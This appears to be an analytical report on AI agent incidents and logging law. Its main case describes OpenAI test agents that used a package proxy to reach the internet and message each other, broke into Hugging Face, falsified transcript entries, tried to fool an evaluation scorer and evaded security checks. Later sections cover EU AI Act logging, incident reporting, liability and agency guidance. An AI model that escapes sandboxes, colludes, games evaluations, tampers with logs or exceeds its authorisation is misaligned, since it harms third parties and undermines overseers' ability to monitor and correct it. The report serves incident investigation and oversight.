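Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. AISI has said it also intends to work with METR to review its own incident.

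METR's list of updates up to 5 November 2026 contains no findings from the Anthropic inquiry, although the list leaves out some of METR's reports. METR did reach a view on the agents' motives in a separate case, the attack on Hugging Face. It also published two other pieces on Anthropic that are easy to confuse with the inquiry. One is a November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. The other is a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but required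 no redactions.

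## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: records under attack by the agents they describe

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they used an internal service it had given them for fetching software packages to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Some also falsified parts of their own transcripts, which investigators later needed to work out what had happened.

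Most of the evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical account of the incident and its response. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

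### A package service with two unintended uses

The agents ran in containers, which are isolated software environments that share a machine. Many tasks need software packages that a container doesn't have. To avoid giving each container access to public download sites, OpenAI ran its own installation of Artifactory, a package service from JFrog. Agents requested packages from Artifactory, which could fetch them from outside.

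Artifactory therefore acted as a proxy for the agents, using a connection that they lacked. OpenAI's network rules were supposed to stop containers from contacting the internet directly, but flaws in Artifactory let agents send other kinds of request through it. Checking the containers' own connections was not enough, because Artifactory could make connections for them that the rules would have refused. In a 1972 study, Anderson had warned of this weakness in supervisors that act for their users.

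The service also connected the agents to one another. OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential, which let them both read and write files. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, without having to exploit any flaw. Because the agents shared a credential, a log that identified users only by credential could not have shown which agent left which note.

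By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced both behaviours. Agents sometimes earned a reward after probing systems outside their task, and the rate at which they shared data through unauthorised channels rose sharply during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack.

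### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools picked up parts of the problem from May onwards.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Its report describes no response |
| 27 June | A scan of network ports inside the research environment | Investigated and let the test continue |
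| 5 July | The failure of Artifactory and signs of a break-in | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were affected |
| 19 July | Unusual requests to an identity system | Stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June was probably the best opportunity to prevent the attack. A day earlier, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym had gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The people who responded to the alert traced the port scan to that test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the wider network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

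The monitoring had worked, and the responders had correctly identified the two misuses the agents would rely on two weeks later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or of how important the messages were. The company now accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Heavy use by the agents brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had taken control of Artifactory. They took the service offline, started a new copy, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the routes they knew the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC, and by that evening they had a new message board.

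Agents could still communicate after the shared credential was removed. Wijk and colleagues explain that posting on the new board required only the minimal permissions agents needed to install packages. They believe Artifactory was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about but kept a shared service that every agent could reach.

### From an impossible task to Hugging Face

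Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to obtain a flag. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, without the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber activity. Some agents could work for days. An agent that couldn't solve its task the intended way often looked for another way to pass, and Artifactory was one of the few services it could reach. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board.

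On 10 July, one of the agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to read files on a server and then to run commands there. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers, the machines or processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They had also taken credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest were copies of OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

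### The records on each side

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed an intrusion three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first the responders saw no link to Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in another company's account, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face about them. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also come across the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside account. These matches identified OpenAI's agents as the likely intruders, nine days after the agents had first read files on a Hugging Face server.

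The two companies held very different evidence. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and could establish what an intruder had touched on its servers. Its evidence did not depend on Artifactory or the agents' transcripts, both of which the agents were trying to manipulate. But a stolen credential and a proxy address in a server log don't show that the requests came from a test, or why an agent sent them. OpenAI had better evidence of who was responsible and why, because it held transcripts in which agents openly discussed the attack during the attack itself. However, its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on employees' use of coding agents and did not cover these tests adequately.

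### How complete the evidence was

Wijk and colleagues made three working visits to OpenAI, at the end of July, on 5 and 6 August, and on 15 and 16 August. They had two main sources.

| Source | Size | Estimated coverage | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main message board | Over 70,000 messages and files | At least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory, by OpenAI's estimate | Other channels, and possible changes before OpenAI copied the board |
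| Transcripts with the agents' reasoning | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board | Container resets, and transcripts that stop early |

They estimated the second figure by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages. For six others they found an agent that had probably written the message or the script behind it, and for one they found nothing. Given the sample size, the true share of messages with a recorded action is plausibly between about 86% and 97%. A separate calculation suggested that container resets had erased 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

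By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the systems that stored it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw no attempt succeed. They thought it unlikely that the board had been materially changed but could not rule it out. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to the new copy of Artifactory.

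The collection was much less complete at first. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Their checks suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI calculated that they had roughly 30% of it. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for the board's location and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They did not learn until that visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying tool calls.

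The board had no reliable way to identify authors, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted as another, some agents started signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, nineteen of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages between them. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators could identify authors more reliably by matching messages with transcripts.

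The order of events was also uncertain. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But the worst estimate was about nine hours off, and the test could not measure accuracy in stretches where clocks were rare. The estimates are good enough for an hour-by-hour history of the attack, but they don't always establish which of two agents acted first.

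### The falsified tool calls

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had made the recorded command or its result differ from what actually happened. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to recognise. The researchers looked for agents that had falsified many calls to achieve a larger purpose and found none. Many agents tried to change earlier entries in their real transcripts, but the researchers found none that had succeeded.

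The count is a minimum, because the model that searched the transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. More skilful falsification would also be harder to find. The investigators argue that successful large-scale tampering should have left signs of intermediate attempts, and they saw none. This is reasonable for the period they studied, but that period ended on 13 July, and agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems afterwards.

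For most purposes, a 7% rate of small tests would barely affect the history of the attack. The more serious problem is that some commands and results were false from the moment the system logged them. Investigators usually trust this part of a transcript more than the model's explanation. A hash chain would have protected the false entries, because it exposes only changes made after logging.

A search found no evidence that agents had manipulated their chains of thought to fool the scorer. Some agents described their falsification experiments plainly next to the false results. The investigators don't know why agents didn't manipulate this part of the transcript, though they suggest that OpenAI's practice of trying not to train on chains of thought may have contributed. Operators can't count on future agents to leave their reasoning unaltered.

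The two reports differ on how far the tampering reached. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none of them affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI had not observed these cases. Neither report resolves the question, which matters to anyone relying on those monitors.

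### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag not obtained through the intended vulnerability. The agents spent days trying to deceive that check, which OpenAI had not switched on.

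Wijk and colleagues infer that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly part of this effort. They think agents were looking for any records of other ExploitGym runs that private datasets there might hold, since these could reveal how the scorer worked. To test this explanation, they had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants, allowing for each agent to have several reasons.

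| Reason detected in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records of other runs for about 30.

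The agents' earlier conduct is stronger evidence for the explanation than these labels are. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board concerned ways to fool the evaluation. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the others understand the scorer. An agent that wanted only its own flag had no reason to do this, especially if it already knew how to calculate the flag.

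OpenAI puts more weight on ordinary cheating, saying that the agents were looking for solutions online and tried to steal them from Hugging Face. The two accounts overlap a lot, since 89 of the 100 agents showed interest in solutions or records of other runs. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the categories were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the labels in detail. Many agents had no clear plan and were looking for anything useful. One of the main coordinators lost interest after others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test, which fits the scorer explanation. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

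The most direct test of what the agents intended would be a rerun in which investigators tell them that the scorer checks only the flag, then see whether they still attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.

The evidence about permission is much clearer here than in the Anthropic and AISI cases. In the transcripts that the investigators searched for such evidence, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Of the agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it anyway.

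A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another went on attacking but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

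Agents often tried to evade automated security checks but rarely wrote about deceiving people. In one exception, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description. OpenAI also reports little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers. Both findings come from using language models to search what the agents wrote.

### An investigation run largely by AI agents

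Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Three people could not have read them in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The computing would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's usual prices.

These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators checked samples by hand, but messages and pieces of reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context.

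Bias was harder to correct than simple errors. The analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The first analysis of the malicious code change with the harmless description did not make clear that the conduct was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review that analysis, it suggested the first agent had been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

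GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected one. They thought that reading about agents helping one another might make collusion more likely.

These weaknesses leave the claims about motive and attitude most exposed to bias, because those claims depend on which passages a model selected and how it summarised them. The basic message counts came from fixed text patterns rather than a model's judgement, and people could check the results of the search for who wrote 100 messages. Both reports put the first command on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00 UTC on 11 July. This agreement is only modest confirmation, because the investigators took some technical details from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and OpenAI drew on the investigators' work. The reports disagree on at least one detail. Wijk and colleagues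 say that the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July found two that worked, while OpenAI says it found 14.

### How independent the investigation was

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control over the investigation for it to be called independent. OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards, in May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own cloud systems. The investigators had seven agreed questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the misconduct. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI had responded.

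OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Critics added that METR and Redwood depend on the company's goodwill for access to the next incident. In their view, OpenAI gets public credit for outside scrutiny while keeping the power to limit it. Some want the law to require investigations of serious incidents, with the access and editorial freedom that transport accident investigators have.

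Wijk and colleagues disclose most of the facts behind these objections. They took no payment but accepted the free computing. They write that METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that these concerns influenced their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but stand by their substantive conclusions. They state at the start of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

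They also point out that OpenAI answered their questions, shared unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice when they reported gaps in the data. This is a fair defence of their published findings. An investigation meant only to reassure the public would hardly have reported that agents had altered the company's transcripts, or that OpenAI's first selection of data had missed most of the relevant activity.

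The defence is weaker on what the report leaves out. The investigators had no mandate to examine the agents' later break-in, which may have given the agents new ways to change records. Access to the main model would have made the investigators' explanation of motive more convincing, but OpenAI decided not to give it to anyone. Voluntary access produced much better evidence than OpenAI's own report alone would have, but the company under investigation still set the limits of the inquiry.

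### What OpenAI planned to change

OpenAI blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory on 20 July and later removed the service from that environment. Its plan of 26 August requires high-risk workloads to run in stronger sandboxes and bars them from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a store of cached pages that some tasks need. Separate controls on the sandbox and the surrounding computer cluster are meant to keep a single failure from opening a route out.

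The main change to monitoring is that OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models. It aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the staff can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

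OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by that reasoning, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

An earlier alert alone would not have been enough. On 27 June, staff received a real alert, understood much of what had caused it, and let the test continue. The rule about pausing applies when staff are unsure whether an alert is real, but in June they were unsure how serious it was. OpenAI therefore also plans to list behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get past security boundaries. Its revised procedure will specify who can pause an activity. If OpenAI enforces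 these rules, they could matter more than the additional detection.

Other planned measures include a common baseline of monitoring for networks and identity systems, extra sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and a tool for halting every run of a particular test. The monitoring, sensors and decoys would give investigators evidence besides the transcripts, but they help only if agents can't reach them too. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud services, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. Stronger isolation should make such access harder, but OpenAI's plan lists no measure specifically to stop agents from altering their own transcripts.

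## Law and official guidance: what logs must contain and what they count for

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read OpenAI's transcripts because the company had kept them and agreed to share them. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) will require some companies to keep logs of what their AI systems do. An EU directive on product liability will let people who suffer damage ask a court to order disclosure of evidence, including logs.

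### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are classified mainly by their intended use. National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Systems built into products that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

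The logging duties would therefore normally apply to an agent that sorts job applications, but not to one that mails a sales report, even if both ran on the same model behind the same gateway. Airline customer service and general programming are not on the list either. The Act also exempts some systems with a listed use if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. This exemption never covers systems that profile people.

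The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, narrowed one of the grounds for classifying an AI system as high-risk. Under its recitals, an AI system is a safety component of a product only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience, as many agents are, don't qualify. Borderline cases remain unsettled because the Commission's classification guidelines were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

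The Omnibus also postponed the duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them would have begun to apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to a note above the legal text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Sources that give August 2026 are out of date, including the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

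### What a high-risk system must record

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
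- the provider's monitoring of the system after it reaches the market;
- monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

The article sets minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a recruitment agent has no such list and must work out which events matter. The article doesn't mention tool calls, arguments, verdicts, prompts or reasoning, and it doesn't require a tamper-evident log.

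ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on logging by AI systems, is meant to help, but it was still a draft in 2025. The Omnibus gives the late preparation of standards as one reason for easing the timetable. Even after a standard is published, providers gain a presumption of compliance from it only if it is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Until such a standard exists, a vendor who claims that a log format satisfies Article 12, as Sharif hopes the Agent Audit Trail will, is offering an interpretation of the article's three broad purposes.

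Interpretations already differ. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* proposes logging each time the system runs, with supporting information, partly so that engineers can identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. It also suggests tracking training experiments and dataset versions, which do not pass through a gateway. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight.

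Suppose a recruitment agent rejects an applicant and a recruiter approves the shortlist without opening the application. A gateway would correctly record the agent's call and the recruiter's approval, but these entries wouldn't show whether the recruiter had seen the reason for the rejection. That would matter a great deal if the applicant alleged discrimination. The paper is persuasive about what an investigator would want to know, but it is less certain that Article 12 requires anyone to record it. The article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and doesn't specify how much that is.

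### Six months of logs

Under Article 19, providers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The words "under their control" matter for agents because the deployer may run the gateway, another company may supply the agent, and a third may run the model, so each may hold part of the evidence. If the agent's supplier never receives the model's reasoning text, Article 19 doesn't require the supplier to obtain and keep it.

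Six months is also short for an investigation that starts with a complaint. A rejected applicant may learn only a year later that the same agent turned down many similar people. By then the provider and the deployer may both have lawfully deleted their logs, unless they had reason to think the system's purpose required keeping them longer.

### When an incident report depends on causation

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

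A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives them as follows:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
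| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting several member states | 2 days |

Providers may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. This is sensible because finding the cause can take time. Anthropic needed about six weeks to correct its first explanation of the Mythos 5 incident, even with full transcripts and access to the model. If companies had to prove the cause before reporting, they would have a reason to investigate slowly.

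Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an incident or malfunction has a causal link to harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. Lawyers call this a but-for test, and replay makes the same comparison. The draft also covers harm that comes through a person's decision. If an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the provider has to report the resulting harm.

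The test usually needs less evidence than explaining why an agent acted. If an agent switches off a pump and a hospital loses its water supply, logs from the pump may be enough to connect the two. The authorities don't need to know whether a web page, a badly worded request or the model's own mistake led to the command until after the incident report, when they judge whether the provider's correction will prevent another incident.

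After reporting, the provider must investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The draft guidance lists software updates, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files among the changes to consider. The rule could conflict with the need to stop an incident quickly. Rebuilding a compromised service, as OpenAI did in early July, may protect other people but destroy evidence. Taking a copy first avoids some of the conflict, and under Article 73 the provider has to notify the authorities but doesn't need their permission.

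The start date of Article 73 is less clear than Article 12's. The amended *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the logging duties and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it seems to have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

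Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under Article 55(1)(c), which has applied since August 2025. The draft guidance does not cover this duty, though Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* suggests that companies may use the guidance as a reference point.

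### Disclosure and presumptions in court

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) concerns compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

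Liability does not depend on fault, so a court doesn't have to decide what an agent intended or whether its maker was careless. A person claiming compensation must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

A claimant rarely has the logs, so the directive lets courts order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible form, which would matter for transcripts that run to millions of tokens.

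The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- The defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

The directive's recitals apply the second condition to a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation. A provider that ignores Article 12 could therefore face a presumption that its product is defective, as well as action by the regulator.

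Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. In technically complex cases, the court must also presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving it after disclosure. According to the recitals, a claimant should not have to explain how an AI system works to show that such difficulties exist. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

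### A deleted photo album

Suppose a company launches a photo-storage app in January 2027 with an agent that tidies customers' libraries. A customer asks the agent to remove duplicates. The next day, an album of family photographs is missing, and she has no other copy.

The app is not high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 12 doesn't require the company to log anything. The customer may still have a claim under the directive, which covers the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes. If she had also used the album for paid work, the directive would give her no claim for the data. There would also be no loss to compensate if the company could restore the album from a backup at no cost to her. National law determines whether she can recover anything for sentimental value.

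With full logs, the company can disclose the customer's request, the agent's call to delete the album, the gateway's verdict, and the state of the library before and after the call. These records would show that the agent deleted the album. The transcript might also show that a comparison tool matched only file names and that the agent mistook different photographs for duplicates. That would help the customer argue that the app was defective, because people can reasonably expect a tool for removing duplicates to keep their only copies.

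The same logs could instead clear the company, for example by showing that someone had deleted the album by hand from the customer's phone an hour before the agent started. They would be good evidence only if the company could show that nobody had altered them.

Some claims would require more evidence than these logs. If the customer argued that the app was defective because text hidden in a shared photograph could hijack the agent, she would have to show that this weakness caused the deletion. That might require rerunning the agent without the hidden text, and the company might no longer have the same model.

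Without logs, the outcome depends on why there are none.

| Reason | What the court may presume | What can still decide the case |
|---|---|---|
| The company has logs but does not disclose them | That the app was defective | Whether the defect caused the loss, and any rebuttal |
| The company never kept logs, and no law required them | Nothing from their absence alone | Whether the customer can show an obvious malfunction, or a likely defect that is excessively difficult to prove |
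| The law required the app to be able to log, and it could not | That the app was defective, if the rule was meant to prevent this kind of damage | Whether the defect caused the loss, and any rebuttal |

The middle row probably applies to this app, and it is the hardest for both sides. The customer knows that the album vanished after she used the agent, but her own mistake or a stolen password could also explain the loss. The company knows no more than she does and would have little evidence to rebut a presumption against it. A company that keeps no logs can't know in advance whether it is avoiding an embarrassing transcript or losing its best defence.

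Deleting logs early has a similar effect. The customer normally has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A company that deletes its logs after six months may have none left "at its disposal" when she sues. Once the company knows of a dispute, it would be wise to keep the remaining logs, because a court is unlikely to treat later deletion as routine.

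The directive would not help everyone an agent harms. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system, including removing another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Even in Europe, that customer would need some other basis for a claim, because a lost place in a class is not an injury, damaged property or destroyed data.

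### What the six cyber agencies recommend

Official security guidance covers more agents than the AI Act but does not bind their operators. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It uses the case of the compromised procurement agent to warn that audit logs can look legitimate. The agencies add that automated detection can also miss such an attack, because detection tools learn what normal activity looks like and activity under a stolen identity resembles it.

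The guidance also describes an incident with no attacker, in which several agents approve payments or update records together and something goes wrong. Because each agent made part of the decision and the logs are scattered, nobody can easily tell which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies warn that agents' logs are large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes the useful entries hard to find, so recording everything doesn't solve this by itself.

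To address both problems, the agencies recommend that operators combine the audit logs of all exchanges between agents. Operators should also log tool use, the information each tool retrieved, and changes of identity and privilege, and use several independent monitors to compare agents' reports with system logs. Agents should run where they cannot write to the logs, and a human should review any request to delete logs before it takes effect. This review would have stopped the patching agent in the agencies' example from deleting the firewall logs.

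The agencies recommend analyzing incidents with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which looks for causes in the whole system instead of a single faulty part. This suits agents better than a search for one decisive step, especially when a broad permission, a vague request and a missing check each contributed. Investigators still need evidence about what each component did.

### NIST's planned project

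The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the narrower question of who an agent is and on whose authority it acts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. Its areas of interest include linking each agent to the user it acts for, linking actions to the agent that took them, and tracking where prompts and other inputs come from. The first stage would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

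The paper is a draft that asks questions, including how agents can "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Intent is much harder to log this way than actions. A gateway can record an action independently of the agent, but intent usually enters a log as the agent's own statement. Mythos 5's written reasoning would have misled investigators just as much in a tamper-proof log.

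The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and the demonstration project is still planned, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session on what NIST learned from the responses. Booth and colleagues intend the project to produce a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. A company could follow the guide voluntarily, and a court might one day use it as evidence of good practice, but it would not create a duty to keep logs.

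### The privacy cost of a full transcript

The six agencies want operators to monitor prompts, memory, internal reasoning and decisions as well as tool calls. A complete transcript helps investigators, but it also creates a second copy of much of the sensitive information an agent gathers, including users' prompts, company documents and the secret keys for other services. The agencies warn that gathering such information in one place attracts attackers.

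Much of the personal data in an agent's transcripts may concern people who never dealt with the agent. If an agent reads an employee's inbox to arrange a meeting, its transcript can include details of a colleague's medical appointment or a stranger's job application. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. The chance that a transcript will be useful in an investigation is a weak reason to keep all of them for years.

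The AI Act does not fully resolve the conflict. *Article 19*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a six-month minimum unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR sets no general number of months, so a provider has to justify its own period. Some logs must contain personal data anyway, because Article 12 requires the logs of biometric systems to identify the people who verified a match.

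An operator can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. It might keep credentials, verdicts and hashes for several years, delete most transcripts after a few months, and preserve the transcripts of any run that leads to a complaint or an alarm. It could also require a second person to approve access to the transcripts, and log that access. Little evidence is lost if someone notices the harm quickly. If nobody does, the surviving records may still show which call the agent made, but the prompts, retrieved pages and reasoning that could help explain it will be gone.

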